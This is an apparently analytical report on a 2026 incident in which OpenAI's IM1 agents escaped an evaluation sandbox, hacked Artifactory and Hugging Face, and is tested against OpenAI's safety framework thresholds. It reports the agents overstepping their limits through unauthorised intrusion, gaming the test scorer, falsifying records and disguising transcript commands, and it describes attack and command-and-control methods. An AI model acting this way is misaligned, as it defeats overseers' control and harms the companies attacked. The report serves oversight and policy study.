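AI Self-improvement is the only part of the old autonomy category that kept binding thresholds. A model reaches the High threshold when it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as if each of them had a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI must then apply its High standard of security controls.

A model reaches the Critical threshold when it can improve itself recursively, with AI research fully automated. OpenAI gives two indicators, either of which is enough. The leading indicator is an agent that surpasses human research scientists. The lagging indicator is a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024. That might be four weeks, and the pace would have to continue for several months. If a model reaches the threshold,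 OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

The breach does not show whether a model has crossed these thresholds, which depend on how much the model speeds up AI research. Stealing credentials does not advance that research, and the breach slowed it because OpenAI delayed its frontier training runs in response. IM1 might be an excellent research assistant, but only research work could show that. The agents' division of labour is suggestive, because a team of AI researchers would need the same skill, but nobody measured what it contributed to research.

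OpenAI's concern about human control does connect the two subjects. It fears that recursive self-improvement could increase capabilities so fast that its oversight would miss new risks. In July, its oversight failed for more ordinary reasons, at the existing pace of progress.

### Loss of control in the legal framework

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers autonomy again, now under the name "loss of control". OpenAI defines this as risks from "the inability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The definition includes a model evading the controls of its developer or user, and autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

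The breach matches much of this definition. Agents evaded OpenAI's controls, and OpenAI failed to direct them, since they did not follow its instruction to use only the specified flaw. OpenAI could still shut them down, as staff began stopping the runs on 19 July, once they understood what was happening. Whether the agents committed the equivalent of theft is less clear. They copied private code and credentials, which many people would call stealing, but the definition's list of crimes omits computer intrusion, which best describes what they did. OpenAI has a separate risk category for cyber offence, but its short definition mainly concerns models that help malicious people.

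#### Which models the document covers

The legal framework covers models that OpenAI has released, and "in some cases" internal ones, for risks that result from circumventing oversight. Sol was public in July, so the framework covers it. IM1, the unreleased model behind most of the attack, is covered only if it qualifies as one of the internal cases. The breach looks like the situation that provision was written for, but OpenAI does not define which internal cases count.

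The document also covers many more scenarios than the Preparedness Framework does because its harm figures are lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage or losses from a single incident.

#### The breach against the three tiers

OpenAI sorts models into three loss-of-control tiers by their autonomy, their ability to deceive and their potential for unauthorised action. The table compares the main elements of each tier with the record of the breach.

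| Tier | Element | Evidence from the breach | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliably completes complex tasks with many steps | Agents combined several flaws over days to reach Hugging Face's internal systems | Met |
| 1 | Deceives in narrow, heavily prompted situations | Agents tried to falsify records without any instruction to do so | Exceeded |
| 2 | Has about the impact of a human expert on complex, sustained work | Agents found new flaws and gained administrator access at another company | Probably met by the group, unknown for one agent |
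| 2 | Can reliably evade many detection methods, including chain-of-thought monitoring | OpenAI was not running those monitors, and agents reasoned openly about cheating | Unknown |
| 3 | Surpasses the most expert humans on most complex projects | The attack tested skill in one field | Unknown |
| 3 | Works autonomously for extended periods | The campaign lasted about five days, and many agents ran for several days | Met, most clearly by the group |
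| 3 | Is so stealthy that monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion | Security tools raised alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, and agents left their reasoning undisguised | Unmet on this evidence |

The agents thus exceeded Tier 1 and showed one feature of Tier 3, but the evidence is not enough to tell whether they reached Tier 2. OpenAI has no rule for a model that meets only part of a tier.

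Detection is the hardest element to assess. OpenAI was not running its chain-of-thought monitors on the agents, so its delay in noticing the breach does not by itself show that they were able to evade detection. OpenAI maintains that the guardrails it uses in its products would have flagged the incident as unsafe.

The agents reasoned openly about their intentions, but this is also only limited evidence that they could not have hidden them. Some had learned to make a transcript show a different command from the one they ran, which resembles one of OpenAI's Tier 2 examples, a model that can find and exploit gaps in monitoring. To find out whether IM1 could reliably evade monitors, OpenAI would have to run it with monitors in place and give it a reason to avoid them.

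The agents' situational awareness, meaning their understanding of their own circumstances, was mixed. Tier 3 describes it as "nuanced". The agents knew they were in a test and reasoned at length about its scorer, but OpenAI found that they were wrong about how it worked.

One of OpenAI's examples for Tier 3 is a model that can acquire resources and expand its capacity "against active countermeasures". The agents did some of this when they got around OpenAI's repairs after the July outage and gained a base on another company's platform. But they did not hold out against Hugging Face's defenders, who knew they were there.

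#### What a tier obliges OpenAI to do

OpenAI describes the tiers as "exploratory", except for risks related to self-improvement, and warns that they may change substantially. Self-improvement is the one part of loss of control that the breach has no bearing on, so everything the agents did in July falls under the exploratory part.

The tiers also have no fixed consequence. OpenAI considers them when deciding whether the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable. If it is not, OpenAI does not deploy the model until it has added enough safeguards. That rule would have changed little in July, because OpenAI never planned to release IM1 and the harm occurred during testing. The announcement of the legal framework states that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for how OpenAI handles the most serious risks. A Tier 2 or Tier 3 finding would therefore not create an autonomy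 threshold in the Preparedness Framework, which contains the duty to halt development.

### The promised rewrite

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to bring its monitoring, alignment and security safeguards together across training and deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) and The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* described the plan more strongly, as a rewrite. The Next Web added that in July OpenAI had dissolved the preparedness team, which was responsible for the framework. It also dated most of the framework to December 2023, which is misleading on autonomy because the provisions that applied to the breach came from the 2025 revision.

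OpenAI did not appear to have published the new version by early December 2026. It still used the existing framework's categories when it classified Astra in September, and its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, described a framework for its new training practices as work in progress. The April 2025 text, which lists Long-range Autonomy as a Research Category, therefore appears to remain in force.

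OpenAI's interim measures give some idea of what a revision might change. The September guidelines propose that the company have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. They also include a section on investigating misalignment incidents. IM1 would have needed such documentation during training, whereas the 2025 framework focuses its checks on deployment until a model reaches or approaches Critical.

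Since August, OpenAI has also required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as Sol. When a monitor flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot. Because an agent's actions trigger this rule, staff can apply it without first agreeing on how autonomous the model is. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

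Two later OpenAI publications suggest that the company is still working out how to organise its limits. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, arranges safeguards by stage: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. In *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". Such a limit would still depend on capability, but capability would be measured against human ability, as it already is in the loss-of-control tiers.

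## Testing the breach against the Critical cybersecurity threshold

OpenAI's framework had no binding threshold for long-range autonomy in July 2026, so the experts who thought the breach had crossed a line relied on its cybersecurity thresholds. Fortune published their arguments on 25 July, four days after OpenAI announced its role in the breach. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said that "it looks awfully like this internally deployed model met the critical criteria" and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project (Fortune spells his name Johnson), thought the system met the threshold on a plain reading. The system had worked alone over a weekend, tried several lines of attack and combined several zero-days. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, argued that if this attack did not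 count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about the threshold. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report. The three experts therefore relied on the company's first short statement, before anyone had described how hundreds of agents shared the work. Later evidence strengthens parts of their case and weakens others.

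### The wording of the clause

A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. One, which can be called the zero-day condition, is that the model can find unknown flaws and build working exploits for them "without human intervention". The exploits must be "of all severity levels" and work in "many hardened real-world critical systems". A hardened system is one that its owner has deliberately strengthened against attack.

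A model meets the attack condition if it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks". The targets must again be hardened, and the model must be able to work from "only a high level desired goal".

The High threshold is similar but lower. A model reaches High if it automates whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that are useful in real operations. An autonomous break-in can therefore meet the High threshold. Whether it also meets the Critical threshold depends on terms that the High definition lacks, such as "many", "all severity levels" and "novel", and on how a hardened target differs from a reasonably hardened one.

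OpenAI does not define these words, but it gives some examples in the framework's description of the associated risk. It mentions attacks on military or industrial systems and on OpenAI's own infrastructure, and says that novel operations include those with "novel zero-days or novel methods of command-and-control". Command-and-control methods are the channels attackers use to direct machines they have taken over. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) provides more guidance by describing the tests that led the company to place Astra at Critical.

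On a strict reading, the record of the breach must show that a single agent met every element of a condition, and any doubt counts against the claim that it did. On a generous reading, the condition's words mean roughly what OpenAI took them to mean in its risk description and its assessment of Astra.

### The zero-day condition

No one disputes that the agents built working zero-day exploits. They used at least three in Artifactory, two of which gave them administrator rights, and two at Hugging Face. OpenAI said in July that its models had found new routes into real systems without access to source code. That is harder than ExploitGym, the test they were supposed to be taking, in which an agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it.

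The agents just as clearly had no human help. No person pointed them to a flaw or corrected an exploit, and the one time staff stepped in before the attack, they repaired the store the agents had taken over. OpenAI accepted slightly more human involvement when it tested Astra against a web browser. Astra produced a working attack after 29 hours, but experts found that this version of the browser lacked some of its normal protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. OpenAI still described this as a test of fully autonomous ability.

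#### All severity levels

The more likely reading of this phrase is that a model's exploits must include the most severe kind, since a model that can build those could presumably build minor ones too. The phrase could also mean that a model must produce exploits of every severity. Johnston conceded that the wording is open to dispute, and suggested that the threshold might require a flaw that gives an attacker control of the kernel, the core of an operating system.

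The record contains no zero-day of that kind, since the kernel flaw the agents exploited on 19 July was already public. The flaws they discovered themselves gave them full control of Artifactory and let them run commands on Hugging Face's production servers. Those flaws are severe by ordinary standards, but they are in applications.

OpenAI's later tests suggest that Johnston had identified the right gap. The company asked Astra to attack a hardened operating system kernel, and within 12 hours the model had found several unknown flaws and used one to gain full privileges. This result is among the main evidence OpenAI relied on, though it does not prove that the company considers a kernel exploit necessary. On a strict reading, then, the July agents did not show exploits of all severity levels, though they probably did on a generous one.

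#### Many hardened critical systems

The breach does not meet the zero-day condition on this element, because the clearly documented zero-days were in two products, Artifactory and Hugging Face's dataset service, which is not many. The agents entered other services mostly with passwords and tokens that people had left online. The application they took over on Modal's platform did not require a login.

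The two products are also probably not "critical systems". For Astra, OpenAI considered three kinds of catastrophe: a self-spreading exploit against widely used software, the disruption of industrial or other critical infrastructure, and a break-in to the financial system costing billions of dollars. An exploit against Artifactory might come close to the first, because companies use it to supply the components for building other software. Hugging Face matters a great deal to AI developers, but its failure would not be comparable to an infrastructure failure such as a power cut.

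The evidence for Astra was much broader. Irregular, a security laboratory that tested the model for OpenAI, gave it 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its successful attacks included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. However, Irregular saw no successful attack by Astra on a fully hardened target, and the model solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI still placed it at Critical, so the company evidently does not require success against the best-defended systems. The range of targets in July was too narrow to meet even that less demanding standard.

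IM1 may have been able to break into many other systems, but the breach shows only what its agents happened to attack while looking for information about one test.

### The attack condition

The attack condition is the better basis for the experts' claim. It does not require many targets or exploits of every severity, so Johnston's doubt does not affect it.

The agents carried out every stage of an attack, from choosing a target to copying its private data. OpenAI states that the group "successfully completed its objectives", but Wijk and colleagues found that by 13 July the agents still had no general way to fool the scorer, which was their goal. The clause concerns the ability to carry out a cyberattack, however, and the attack succeeded even though the agents' attempt to cheat the scorer failed.

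#### Whether the strategy was novel

Some of the agents' methods were at least unusual. The agents controlled the machines they had captured at Hugging Face by posting instructions in a public dataset on Hugging Face's site, which the machines checked every few seconds. In another case, an agent had a public screenshot service display stolen data, then read the data from the screenshot. OpenAI describes this as a creative combination of publicly available tools.

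A sceptic could reply that human attackers have long hidden their instructions in ordinary web services, and that most serious intrusions consist of breaking in, raising one's privileges and moving from machine to machine. OpenAI's technical report supports this view in places. It compares the group's behaviour to that of coordinated human attackers and says that such groups "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions". The report does call the attacker, a collective of automated agents acting without authorisation, unprecedented, but that does not mean its strategies were new.

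However, the framework's own examples support the experts' view. If novel zero-days make an operation novel, this one qualifies, because it involved several. A strict reader would have to disregard those examples and require a plan of attack that no one had seen before. Even then, the operation could reasonably qualify, because hundreds of agents shared exploits through a hijacked package store.

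#### The exposed credentials

The attack on Hugging Face began with exposed logins, so one might conclude that the agents got in without having to defeat any security, and that the breach is better evidence of users' carelessness than of the model's capability.

The exposed logins helped the agents less than this suggests. They belonged to ordinary users of the site and let the agents upload files, which anyone with a free account can do. Agents had tried to register accounts, but Hugging Face rejected some of them as bots, and OpenAI says it has seen no successful registration. The logins therefore mainly gave the agents what a free account would have. To get from there into Hugging Face's internal systems, the agents needed zero-days. They later used many more credentials, but they had stolen those from the machines they had broken into, as a human attacker would have done.

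Exposed credentials played a larger part elsewhere in the attack. For example, they gave the agents a storage account on another company's service, where the agents kept files they used. None of this disqualifies the breach under the clause, which requires a novel strategy but not that every step be difficult.

#### Whether the target was hardened

OpenAI has come close to conceding that the breach meets this element. It wrote in its technical report that the incident showed autonomous agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments", which nearly repeats the threshold's wording. But the phrase appears in advice to other organisations about their defences, not in a finding by the Safety Advisory Group, and OpenAI may have used "hardened" loosely.

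Hugging Face's defences were strong in some respects and weak in others. The company kept its private code behind a protected network, which the agents got past only by using stolen network credentials. Its access controls contained a Sol agent, and its staff detected the intrusion on their own. However, part of the system for reading uploaded files ran without a sandbox, and keys found on one machine led to administrator access elsewhere within hours. The High threshold's phrase "reasonably hardened" describes these defences fairly well. Without a definition of "hardened", no one can say how much more a company would have to do for its systems to qualify under the Critical threshold.

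#### A goal that nobody set

No one asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, and their assigned tasks were narrow. The attack condition, read literally, describes a different situation, in which a person states a broad goal and the model works out how to achieve it.

The literal reading is hard to defend, because "given only" is meant to limit how much help a model may receive. An agent that devises an attack on its own initiative has had less help than one whose user asked for an attack, so it would be odd to count it as less capable. The evaluation's prompts did steer the agents towards hacking by telling them to pursue advanced exploitation, but any test of hacking ability steers agents towards hacking.

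A better objection is that the agents could choose their victim. They turned to Hugging Face after one of them noticed a restricted dataset there and others found working logins. OpenAI says they also tried various other exploits, which failed. The breach therefore shows that IM1's agents could find a target they were able to break into, which is easier than breaking into an assigned one. OpenAI's tests of Astra avoided this problem, because staff picked the browser and the operating system and gave the model little more than an initial prompt stating the goal.

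### One model or hundreds of agents

Both conditions refer to what "a model" can do, but about 700 agents took part in the attack. If "a model" means a single running agent, the breach proves much less than it first seemed to. If it means the trained system, every IM1 agent was a copy of the same model, and their joint work counts as something that model can do.

OpenAI's practice supports the wider meaning. It tests models with the best supporting software available, and its framework covers "any agentic system" that substantially advances the frontier of capability, including significant agents that OpenAI deploys only internally. In the expert-led tests, Astra could use up to 64 subagents, and OpenAI counted the results as Astra's. It would therefore be hard for OpenAI to argue that an achievement isn't a model's own because several copies contributed to it.

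OpenAI could still argue that July was different. Subagents work for one lead agent through a tool that OpenAI provides, whereas the July agents began with separate tasks and built their own means of communication, and a few of them ran on Sol. The July agents were also more than ten times as numerous as those in the Astra tests. Few criminals could afford to run so many agents for days, so a test of what a malicious customer might do with a model should perhaps use fewer. That argument does not apply to the danger that a model acts on its own inside OpenAI, because the relevant number there is how many copies the company runs, and in July it had launched tens of thousands of agents.

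It is also unclear how much the attack depended on the number of agents. Wijk and colleagues judged that the group achieved things a lone agent probably could not, but they were referring mainly to the efforts to fool the scorer, in which some agents took risks to benefit others. The investigators add that it is hard to tell how much coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them.

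OpenAI attributes the main chain of compromise in the attack on Hugging Face to "an instance" of IM1, but the message board shows that a few agents made the decisive discoveries and hundreds more joined in to exploit them. The agent that found the logins also worked out how to make Hugging Face's servers disclose files, and another agent reproduced the method and posted it. A third, called JAN183411, ran commands on the servers and then coordinated many of the other agents.

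OpenAI could have settled the matter by giving a single IM1 agent a copy of a similar system to attack, but it has published no such experiment. OpenAI deactivated the model after the breach, and Wijk and colleagues could not query it.

The table gives a verdict for each element on both readings. The last row applies to both conditions.

| Condition | Element | What the record shows | Strict reading | Generous reading |
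|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-day | Working zero-day exploits | At least three in Artifactory and two at Hugging Face | Met | Met |
| Zero-day | All severity levels | Full control of Artifactory and commands run on production servers, but no kernel zero-day | Not shown | Probably met |
| Zero-day | Many hardened, real-world critical systems | Zero-days in two products, neither clearly critical | Not met | Not shown |
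| Zero-day | No human intervention | No person helped to find or build the exploits | Met | Met |
| Attack | Novel strategy | New zero-days and unusual control channels, combined with familiar methods | Doubtful | Met |
| Attack | Devised and carried out end to end | A complete intrusion, from choosing the target to copying data | Met | Met |
| Attack | Hardened targets | OpenAI used the word "hardened", but the defences had serious gaps | Not shown | Met |
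| Attack | Only a high-level goal | No person set the attack as a goal, and the agents chose their own target | Not met | Met |
| Both | The work of a model | A few IM1 agents made the main discoveries, with hundreds of others involved | Not shown | Met |

On a strict reading, the breach satisfies neither condition. On a generous reading it satisfies the attack condition, which would be enough for Critical.

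### How much one success proves

A single successful attack does not show that a model can repeat it, but the clause only refers to what a model "can" do, and OpenAI's own tests of Astra often count a task as solved if the model manages it once. ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build exploits for known flaws in a browser component, gives full marks for a flaw if any of five attempts gains full control. Irregular reported that Astra solved nine of ten long attack scenarios at least once, with an average success rate of 59%.

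A real attack can also be better evidence of capability than a benchmark, because a model may already know the software flaws that the benchmark uses. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspects that the model remembered some of the flaws from its training data. In one case Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been assigned, recalled another from the following year and used that instead. IM1 could not have remembered the flaws at Hugging Face, because no one had published them.

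The July record also contains more than one success. Agents broke into Artifactory before OpenAI rebuilt it and again afterwards, through different flaws. On 9 July two IM1 agents independently took control of the machine that hosted their sandbox. However, most of these successes involved the same few systems, and the record lacks a reliable count of the failures. With so many agents and such large budgets, each agent's chance of success may have been very small. That would matter for estimating how much damage one criminal with one subscription could do, but it matters less for a threshold about severe harm, because an attacker needs only one way in.

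A later OpenAI test, Sandbox Bench, gives a rough idea of how capable IM1 was. It has 22 targets in the kinds of software that surround a sandbox, all but one with zero-days. Astra broke 10. Sol broke one, and failed against every file reader and network proxy. In July, IM1 agents had broken through both kinds of software in real systems, exploiting Artifactory, which acted as a proxy, and file-reading software at Hugging Face. This suggests that IM1, given many attempts, was closer in capability to Astra than to Sol. The comparison is loose because the targets were different and OpenAI published Sandbox Bench results only for Astra and Sol.

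### How OpenAI classified the two models

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company had assessed earlier models, including Sol, at High and not at Critical. Evidence from the breach is consistent with that assessment, because Sol agents mostly reused what IM1 agents had discovered.

OpenAI has not published a capability level for IM1. On 28 July it said it would review the matter with the Safety Advisory Group and a board committee "under our Preparedness Framework" once its investigation was complete. The technical report says that the investigation and repairs went through the company's safety governance, but it does not report a decision about IM1's capability. By 18 August OpenAI was describing the breach and the signs that Astra might be Critical as separate developments.

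OpenAI's later statements about Astra differ in what they imply about earlier models. On 1 September, OpenAI called Astra "the first model we are designating" at Critical, which leaves open whether an earlier model had the capability without the designation. Two days later, the system card called it the company's "first model to reach" that level. If that is meant literally, IM1 had not reached it. Fortune (2026) described Astra as the first such model that OpenAI plans to release, which fits either possibility.

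OpenAI does not appear to have explained why it left IM1 without a designation. It might argue that the framework did not cover IM1, since a small number of staff used the model for research and the company never meant to release it. This argument would be weak, because Critical safeguards apply during development whatever the plans for release, and the Safety Advisory Group has to decide when coverage is unclear. OpenAI might also have seen no practical need for a designation. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of IM1 and of the models derived from it, so a designation would have changed little about how it handled them. But the public would have learned what kind of model had carried out the attack. The remaining possibility is that OpenAI applied the clause to IM1 and concluded that the model did not meet it, perhaps because so many agents had been involved. That conclusion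 would be defensible on a strict reading, but OpenAI would then have read the clause more strictly for IM1 than it did for Astra a few weeks later.

OpenAI could also have applied a lower standard. On 7 August it began to treat Astra with additional caution because it "cannot rule out" Critical capability, well before it decided that the model had crossed the threshold. The case that IM1 met this lower standard is much stronger. After its agents had found several zero-days and broken into another company's production systems without direction, OpenAI would have needed good evidence to rule out Critical, and it has not published any. Of the three positions that Fortune reported in July, Wildeford's has therefore held up best. The breach does not prove that IM1 was Critical, but OpenAI should still explain why it was not.

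## Testing whether misalignment safeguards were already required

OpenAI can be required to guard against misalignment even when a model is below Critical. It had placed GPT-5.6 Sol at High in cybersecurity before the breach, and IM1 proved better at hacking than Sol, so the safeguards required at High matter whether or not IM1 reached Critical. People were already arguing about those safeguards in February 2026, five months before the breach, in connection with a different model.

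### The High clause and the disputed phrase

OpenAI's framework gives each threshold a row in a table, with columns for the capability's definition, the "associated risk of severe harm" and the "risk-specific safeguard guidelines". For High cybersecurity capability, the guidelines require OpenAI to meet its High standard of security controls, have safeguards against misuse for external deployment, and have safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". OpenAI should also contribute to better policies and tools for cyberdefence. Cybersecurity is the only Tracked Category whose guidelines at High include safeguards against misalignment.

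None of the four entries mentions autonomy. The disputed phrase is in the risk column, which describes two dangers. The first is that a model could automate existing kinds of attack and greatly increase the number of attacks. The description of the second begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", meaning roughly the ability to carry out a long and harmful plan without human direction. A model with both abilities might get past OpenAI's sandboxes and monitoring, which would weaken the company's control over every other risk.

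Read literally, the clause requires misalignment safeguards whenever OpenAI deploys a High model internally on a large scale. OpenAI reads it as requiring them only if the model also has Long-range Autonomy.

The wording favours the literal reading. Where OpenAI wanted to limit a safeguard, it put the limit in the entry, as it did with "large-scale". OpenAI's best reply is that the safeguards are "risk-specific", and the only misalignment risk in the row involves autonomy. Its procedure for choosing safeguards also starts from how the associated risk could arise in a particular deployment.

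Doubt about the clause also predates the dispute. In April 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman wrote on ailabwatch that High cyber capability would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards. He added in a footnote that the safeguards might apply only with long-range autonomy, and that "it's not clear".

In practice, the readings differ mainly in what OpenAI has to prove. Under the framework, OpenAI can cite a model's lack of autonomy as one argument that the misalignment risk is low enough. On the literal reading, OpenAI would have to make that argument in a Safeguards Report, support it with tests and persuade the Safety Advisory Group. On OpenAI's own reading, it doesn't have to write the report until it concludes that the model has the ability.

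### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence of High capability. But the model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking benchmarks, so the company could not rule out High capability and chose to be cautious.

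The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the misalignment safeguards its framework required. The allegation mattered legally because California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) had taken effect in January. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the act requires major developers to follow their published frameworks and forbids misleading statements about compliance. The case could have become the law's first test.

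In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher sets out the Midas Project's case. OpenAI states in the system card's introduction that it was activating the safeguards associated with High capability, but on page 29 it concedes that its measures might appear to fall short. OpenAI had been monitoring internal use of its coding agents for five months, but it did so asynchronously, reviewing what a model did without being able to stop it. OpenAI acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment.

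OpenAI argued that it owed no such report. In the system card, it said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could give the impression that every internal deployment at High needed the safeguards. It said it had meant the safeguards to apply only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" in proxy evaluations, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. The company said it was confident it had complied with the law.

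#### The evidence on autonomy

OpenAI used proxies because it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and had not decided what result would show that a model had it. The only proxy it named was TerminalBench, which tests how well agents complete tasks on a command line. Without a threshold, even a very high score could not have established whether a model had long-range autonomy.

The other results in the system card are mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, and OpenAI thought the model's performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model continue to make progress on difficult hacking problems after tens of hours. On the day it published the system card, OpenAI also wrote in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that models could now work autonomously "for hours or even days".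 But GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, a test of long, multi-stage attacks run by Irregular, and OpenAI noted that its own simulated networks had no active defenders. It was therefore less clear that the model could complete a seriously harmful operation alone than that it could work for a long time.

Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that OpenAI should have admitted departing from its plan or changed the plan before the release, and said the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* and made a stronger argument that holds even if OpenAI is right about the clause. OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of capability. Mowshowitz argued that OpenAI could not rule out long-range autonomy either, so it should likewise have assumed that the model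 had it.

OpenAI's framework sets no threshold for Long-range Autonomy, so formally there was no level to assume. But this reasoning makes a binding safeguard depend on an ability that OpenAI had no reliable way to detect, and a developer can go without the safeguard for as long as it takes to build the test.

No authority appears to have decided who was right. The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation, and Gallagher notes that no independent body exists to resolve such disputes before a model's release. OpenAI promised to make its meaning explicit in a future version of the framework. It does not appear to have published that version, so the note in the system card remains the main clarification.

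### Both readings applied to July

The breach removed most of the practical difference between the readings. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Fortune that the model behind the attack "clearly has long-range autonomy, so where are the safeguards now". IM1's agents had worked for several days without human direction on a cyberattack, which is the example OpenAI gives in its definition of long-range autonomy. The definition also covers social engineering "when needed", but the agents got in without it.

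"Clearly" is still a little too strong. The evidence is better for the IM1 agents as a group than for any one of them, and weaker still for Sol. The breach also doesn't prove that the Midas Project was right about GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier model.

OpenAI had evidence of this autonomy before the breach, which weakens another possible defence: that it learned of the autonomy only from the breach and so could not have owed the safeguards beforehand. Agents had already taken over Artifactory on their own before OpenAI restarted the evaluations in July. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, also describes how OpenAI paused internal access to a model trained for long-running tasks after limited use revealed failures that existing tests had missed. By that date, OpenAI had restored limited access under new monitoring. It therefore knew from its own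 experience that long-running models needed additional safeguards, even if it had not formally found that IM1 had Long-range Autonomy.

Failing to follow the High clause probably carried less legal risk in July than in February, because OpenAI now had a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the California law. Such a failure would still have broken OpenAI's promise, but it would not necessarily have breached the law.

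### Whether the framework covered the July tests

On either reading, OpenAI had to have the misalignment safeguards in place only for "large-scale internal deployment". Its best defence is therefore that the framework did not cover IM1 or that the tests were not a deployment.

#### A research prototype

The framework applies to "any new or updated deployment" with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that an existing Safeguards Report does not address. OpenAI's examples include every frontier model "that we plan to deploy externally". IM1 does not fit that example, since OpenAI describes it as a prototype not intended for release.

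Another of the framework's examples fits better. It covers agentic systems, "including significant agents deployed only internally", if they represent "a substantial increase in the capability frontier". IM1 ran as an agent, and in July it got through real defences that stopped Sol, OpenAI's newest public model at the time. In May, OpenAI may still have been measuring IM1 and not yet have known how far ahead it was, but that explanation would be much less convincing after IM1 agents took over Artifactory in June.

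OpenAI also promises to bring a model under the framework at "an appropriate checkpoint during development" if its forecasts and threat models indicate a potential severe risk before release. The framework can therefore cover a prototype, but OpenAI decides whether it does. If coverage is ambiguous, the Safety Advisory Group has the final say. OpenAI has not published a decision by the group on IM1, so outsiders can argue only that the group should have covered the model, not that it did.

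#### An evaluation as a deployment

The framework does not define "deployment", but it consistently places testing before it. Covered models undergo automated evaluations "prior to deployment", and the results help OpenAI decide which safeguards a deployment needs. If every evaluation were a deployment, OpenAI would need the safeguards in place before running the tests that help it decide whether they are necessary.

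The case for calling the July tests a deployment rests on their scale and risk. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, let many of them run for days and connected them to a service used elsewhere in its research. "Large-scale" could refer to the number of agents as well as the number of employees who use them. The risk column describes a model that gets past sandboxes and monitoring, which can happen in a test as easily as in ordinary work.

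The narrower meaning is more natural, because "deployment" usually means putting a model to use, and OpenAI was testing these agents, not using them for work. A small number of staff also used IM1 for research, which is a kind of internal deployment. So the breach does not clearly show that OpenAI broke the misalignment requirement, though it does show why the company needed the safeguards. On this reading, OpenAI could have fully complied with the clause by protecting its internal coding agents and still left the evaluations exposed.

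#### Tests with safeguards switched off

Under the framework, OpenAI should test for dangerous capabilities with some safeguards removed, using a version of the model with "a negligible rate of safety-based refusals". According to the OpenAI technical report, the company ran ExploitGym without the classifiers that normally stop its models from pursuing high-risk hacking. Those classifiers could have ended an attempt early and made the model look less capable, so turning them off followed the framework.

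The same reasoning does not justify leaving out monitoring. A monitor that reads a transcript and alerts staff does not make the agent worse at hacking, and neither does a stronger sandbox. An agent might behave differently if it knows someone is watching, but an attacker's copy of the model would have the same skills either way. OpenAI now requires monitoring for evaluations of its stronger models, so it evidently considers monitoring compatible with those evaluations.

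The framework does not explicitly require capability tests to be monitored. The nearest provision is a promise to review whether safeguards are sufficient if there is "reasonable evidence" that they are not working as expected. The Artifactory takeover was such evidence, and OpenAI's response to it was incomplete. However, the promise is in a part about safeguards for covered deployments, so it applied to the tests only if the framework itself applied to them.

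### The five claims about misalignment

Where the High clause applies, OpenAI must show that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of a misaligned model getting around human control and causing severe harm. The framework lists five claims OpenAI can use to show this, and for each plausible known route to severe harm, at least one must hold.

| Claim | What OpenAI would assert | In the July tests | In released products |
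|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of autonomous capability | The model cannot carry out the harm on its own | False for IM1, uncertain for Sol | Increasingly hard to argue |
| Value alignment | The model avoids harm in new situations without instructions | False | Unproven |
| Instruction alignment | The model consistently follows instructions, and these rule out severe harm | False | Arguable |
| System oversight | People and AI monitors detect and prevent harmful actions | False | Arguable |
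| System architecture | The model lacks the access it would need to cause harm | False | Arguable for some products |

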